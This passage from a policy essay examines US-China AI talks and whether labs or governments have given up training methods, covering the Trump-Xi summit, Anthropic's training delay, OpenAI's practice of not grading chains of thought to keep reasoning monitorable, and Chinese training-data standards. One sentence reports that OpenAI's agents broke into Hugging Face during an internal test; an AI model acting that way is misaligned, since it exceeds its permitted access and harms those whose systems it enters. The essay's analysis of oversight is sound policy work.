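Neither statement appears in the official Chinese account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, in which Xi urges both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention guardrails or the military. Xi's wording is consistent with what Bessent described, but the evidence for an agreement comes only from the US side.

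Bessent's own description was also ambiguous. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. If an officer approved an operation and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

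Both countries would give up little by agreeing that people must authorize major military operations. Few commanders want software to start one without them, and the Pentagon has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012. Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country would also struggle to detect a breach by the other, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered the launch.

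None of these understandings covers how labs train models. The military one covers how AI is used, the channel is for responding after something has gone wrong, and the two governments have not agreed on what the guardrails would be. "Human control" could one day include training, since how a model is trained affects whether people can control it, but neither leader has publicly made that connection.

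Trump and Xi spoke very differently about rules for AI companies. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the same contrast in September, when Trump wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

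Xi's position sounds more favourable to restraint, but so far Beijing has not had to give anything up for it. China's foreign ministry has also repeated that it wants any global rules to come mainly from the United Nations (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The UN has no power to inspect a lab, and its many members would take years to agree. In a speech to business leaders the day before the summit, Xi called for closer coordination on AI and also expressed pride in China's growing number of large models (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

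The two sides also kept chip controls separate from AI safety. The US Commerce Department announced the limits on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and there is no sign that Washington offered to soften them in return for anything. Washington may have had less to offer than it hoped. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He has an interest in saying so because he belongs to the government that approved the sales, but his explanation is consistent with Beijing's earlier ban on the H20.

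Some specialists would not expect more restraint at this stage. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts from both governments meet often to share information, without bargaining over concessions, and that talks on export controls stay separate. Red lines and limits on releasing models could follow once the two sides trust each other a little more. That order makes sense if the obstacle is a lack of trust, as in a stag hunt, but more trust won't help if the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

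Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, expects them to favour easier subjects such as farm trade, where quick results could build trust.

### What American labs have held back

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published AI's equivalent of Berg's letter, an open letter in which it asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did. Berg's committee had asked for a pause on two kinds of experiment and included some of the scientists who would otherwise have done them, whereas the institute was asking companies to stop making their next product.

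The clearest pause since then is Anthropic's. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

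The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can use smaller experiments during the delay to improve the methods for the postponed run, and because no other lab has agreed to wait. The 14 days are well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei proposes for the whole industry. Like the biologists before Asilomar, Anthropic is postponing work, but it isn't giving up a method. Still, a lab in a close race voluntarily accepted a delay, which the most pessimistic view of competition would not predict.

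Anthropic had already dropped a stronger promise in February 2026. Its 2023 safety policy had committed it not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant stopping on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic kept the promise only until it began to look like a competitive disadvantage, and Kaplan's reason is the one the pessimistic argument predicts, although he probably had American competitors in mind as much as Chinese ones.

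OpenAI aims not to grade its models' chains of thought. This is closer to restraint about a method, since the company gives up a simple way to make a model's reasoning look better. It seems to lose little by doing so, though, and outsiders would not have known that it had accidentally graded some chains of thought if it hadn't told them.

The US government has asked for even less. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required labs to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, about 30 times what V3's pretraining took. It did not forbid any of them, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump and several companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Minimum standards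 for internal controls are due by the end of January. None of these steps rules out any training method, but the auditors could later help verify an agreement with China.

### What Chinese rules require of training

Chinese regulation covers more of the training process than American regulation, but it is mainly about content. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, apply to training data as well as the finished service. Article 7 requires developers to use data from lawful sources, get consent for personal information, and try to make the data more accurate and diverse. Under Article 8, a lab that has people label its data must write clear rules for them, train them and check samples of their work.

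*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, set numerical limits on illegal and harmful material in training data. A lab must sample each source of text before collecting it and exclude the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It must then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection by hand, and at least 98% of them must be acceptable. The listed harms range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025.

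The 2024 standard also requires labs to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main criteria for judging results during training. This doesn't forbid any method, since a lab can meet the requirement with RL, supervised fine-tuning or both. It may even work against the precaution that OpenAI tries to follow, because if regulators count a visible chain of thought as output, a Chinese lab has a legal reason to penalise unacceptable reasoning. DeepSeek's safety judge for R1 did score the chain of thought along with the answer, though DeepSeek hasn't said whether the standard influenced that choice.

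Article 2 of the *Interim Measures* also makes a large exemption for research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The measures therefore don't limit what a lab trains or how, as long as it keeps the model to itself. The rules for gene editing similarly allow work on embryos in the laboratory but not pregnancies. That is reasonable when the harm begins with a pregnancy, but less reassuring for AI, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

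Chinese companies have also made voluntary commitments. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and invest in safety research. These commitments are much like those in the White House accord, and they don't limit training either. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, lists loss of control over AI as a danger, but it is non-binding guidance.

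Companies from both countries have made one promise that does cover development. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached it. By the end of 2025, the evaluation organisation METR had counted 12 companies with published safety policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's change of policy shows that a company can easily rewrite such a promise when it begins to matter.

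### Has anyone given up a training method?

Restraint can take at least four forms where training is concerned, and the record differs a lot between them.

| Possible limit | Closest step so far | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning readable | OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought; DeepSeek rewarded R1 for staying in one language | Little: a slightly lower programming score in DeepSeek's test |
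| Limit the share of outcome-based RL | None | – |
| Forgo designs that reason without text | None; OpenAI reportedly used looping in Astra | – |
| Cap how well the base model predicts text | OpenAI has proposed a cap; Anthropic put off one pretraining run | At least six weeks for one company |

Labs have held back only from methods they could give up with little loss. DeepSeek, for example, accepted slightly worse performance when it used a language reward to make R1 easier to read. It did this for its users, not to help anyone monitor the model, so it would probably have done the same without any concern about safety. Limits that benefit a lab commercially, as this one does, don't need a treaty and aren't threatened by rivalry.

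No lab or government has publicly given up a method that makes models much more capable. RL on final answers has spread to every leading lab since R1, and DeepSeek has expanded its own use of it. Nobody has offered to limit it, and neither government has asked labs to do so. The proposal for a cap on perplexity shows that labs are at least willing to discuss burdensome limits, but OpenAI hasn't said that it would keep to a cap if other labs didn't.

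This supports the pessimistic argument's conclusion more than its explanation. If fear of the other country were the main obstacle, one would expect a government to have rejected limits it wanted because its rival wouldn't adopt them. Trump does cite competition with China, but he also generally opposes strong regulation. Beijing has written detailed rules about what a model may say without waiting for Washington, and has not tried to regulate how a model learns to reason. Neither government seems to have decided yet that any particular training method is dangerous enough to give up.

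The record is also short. Official talks resumed only in September 2026, the same month the looping in Astra became public. Berg's committee had an advantage that nobody has in AI, because the people who understood the danger were also the ones who would have to stop, and they could describe the risky experiments in two sentences. Researchers still disagree about whether RL, better pretraining or looped designs do the most harm to readable reasoning, so even a government that wanted to restrain its labs would struggle to say what they should stop doing.
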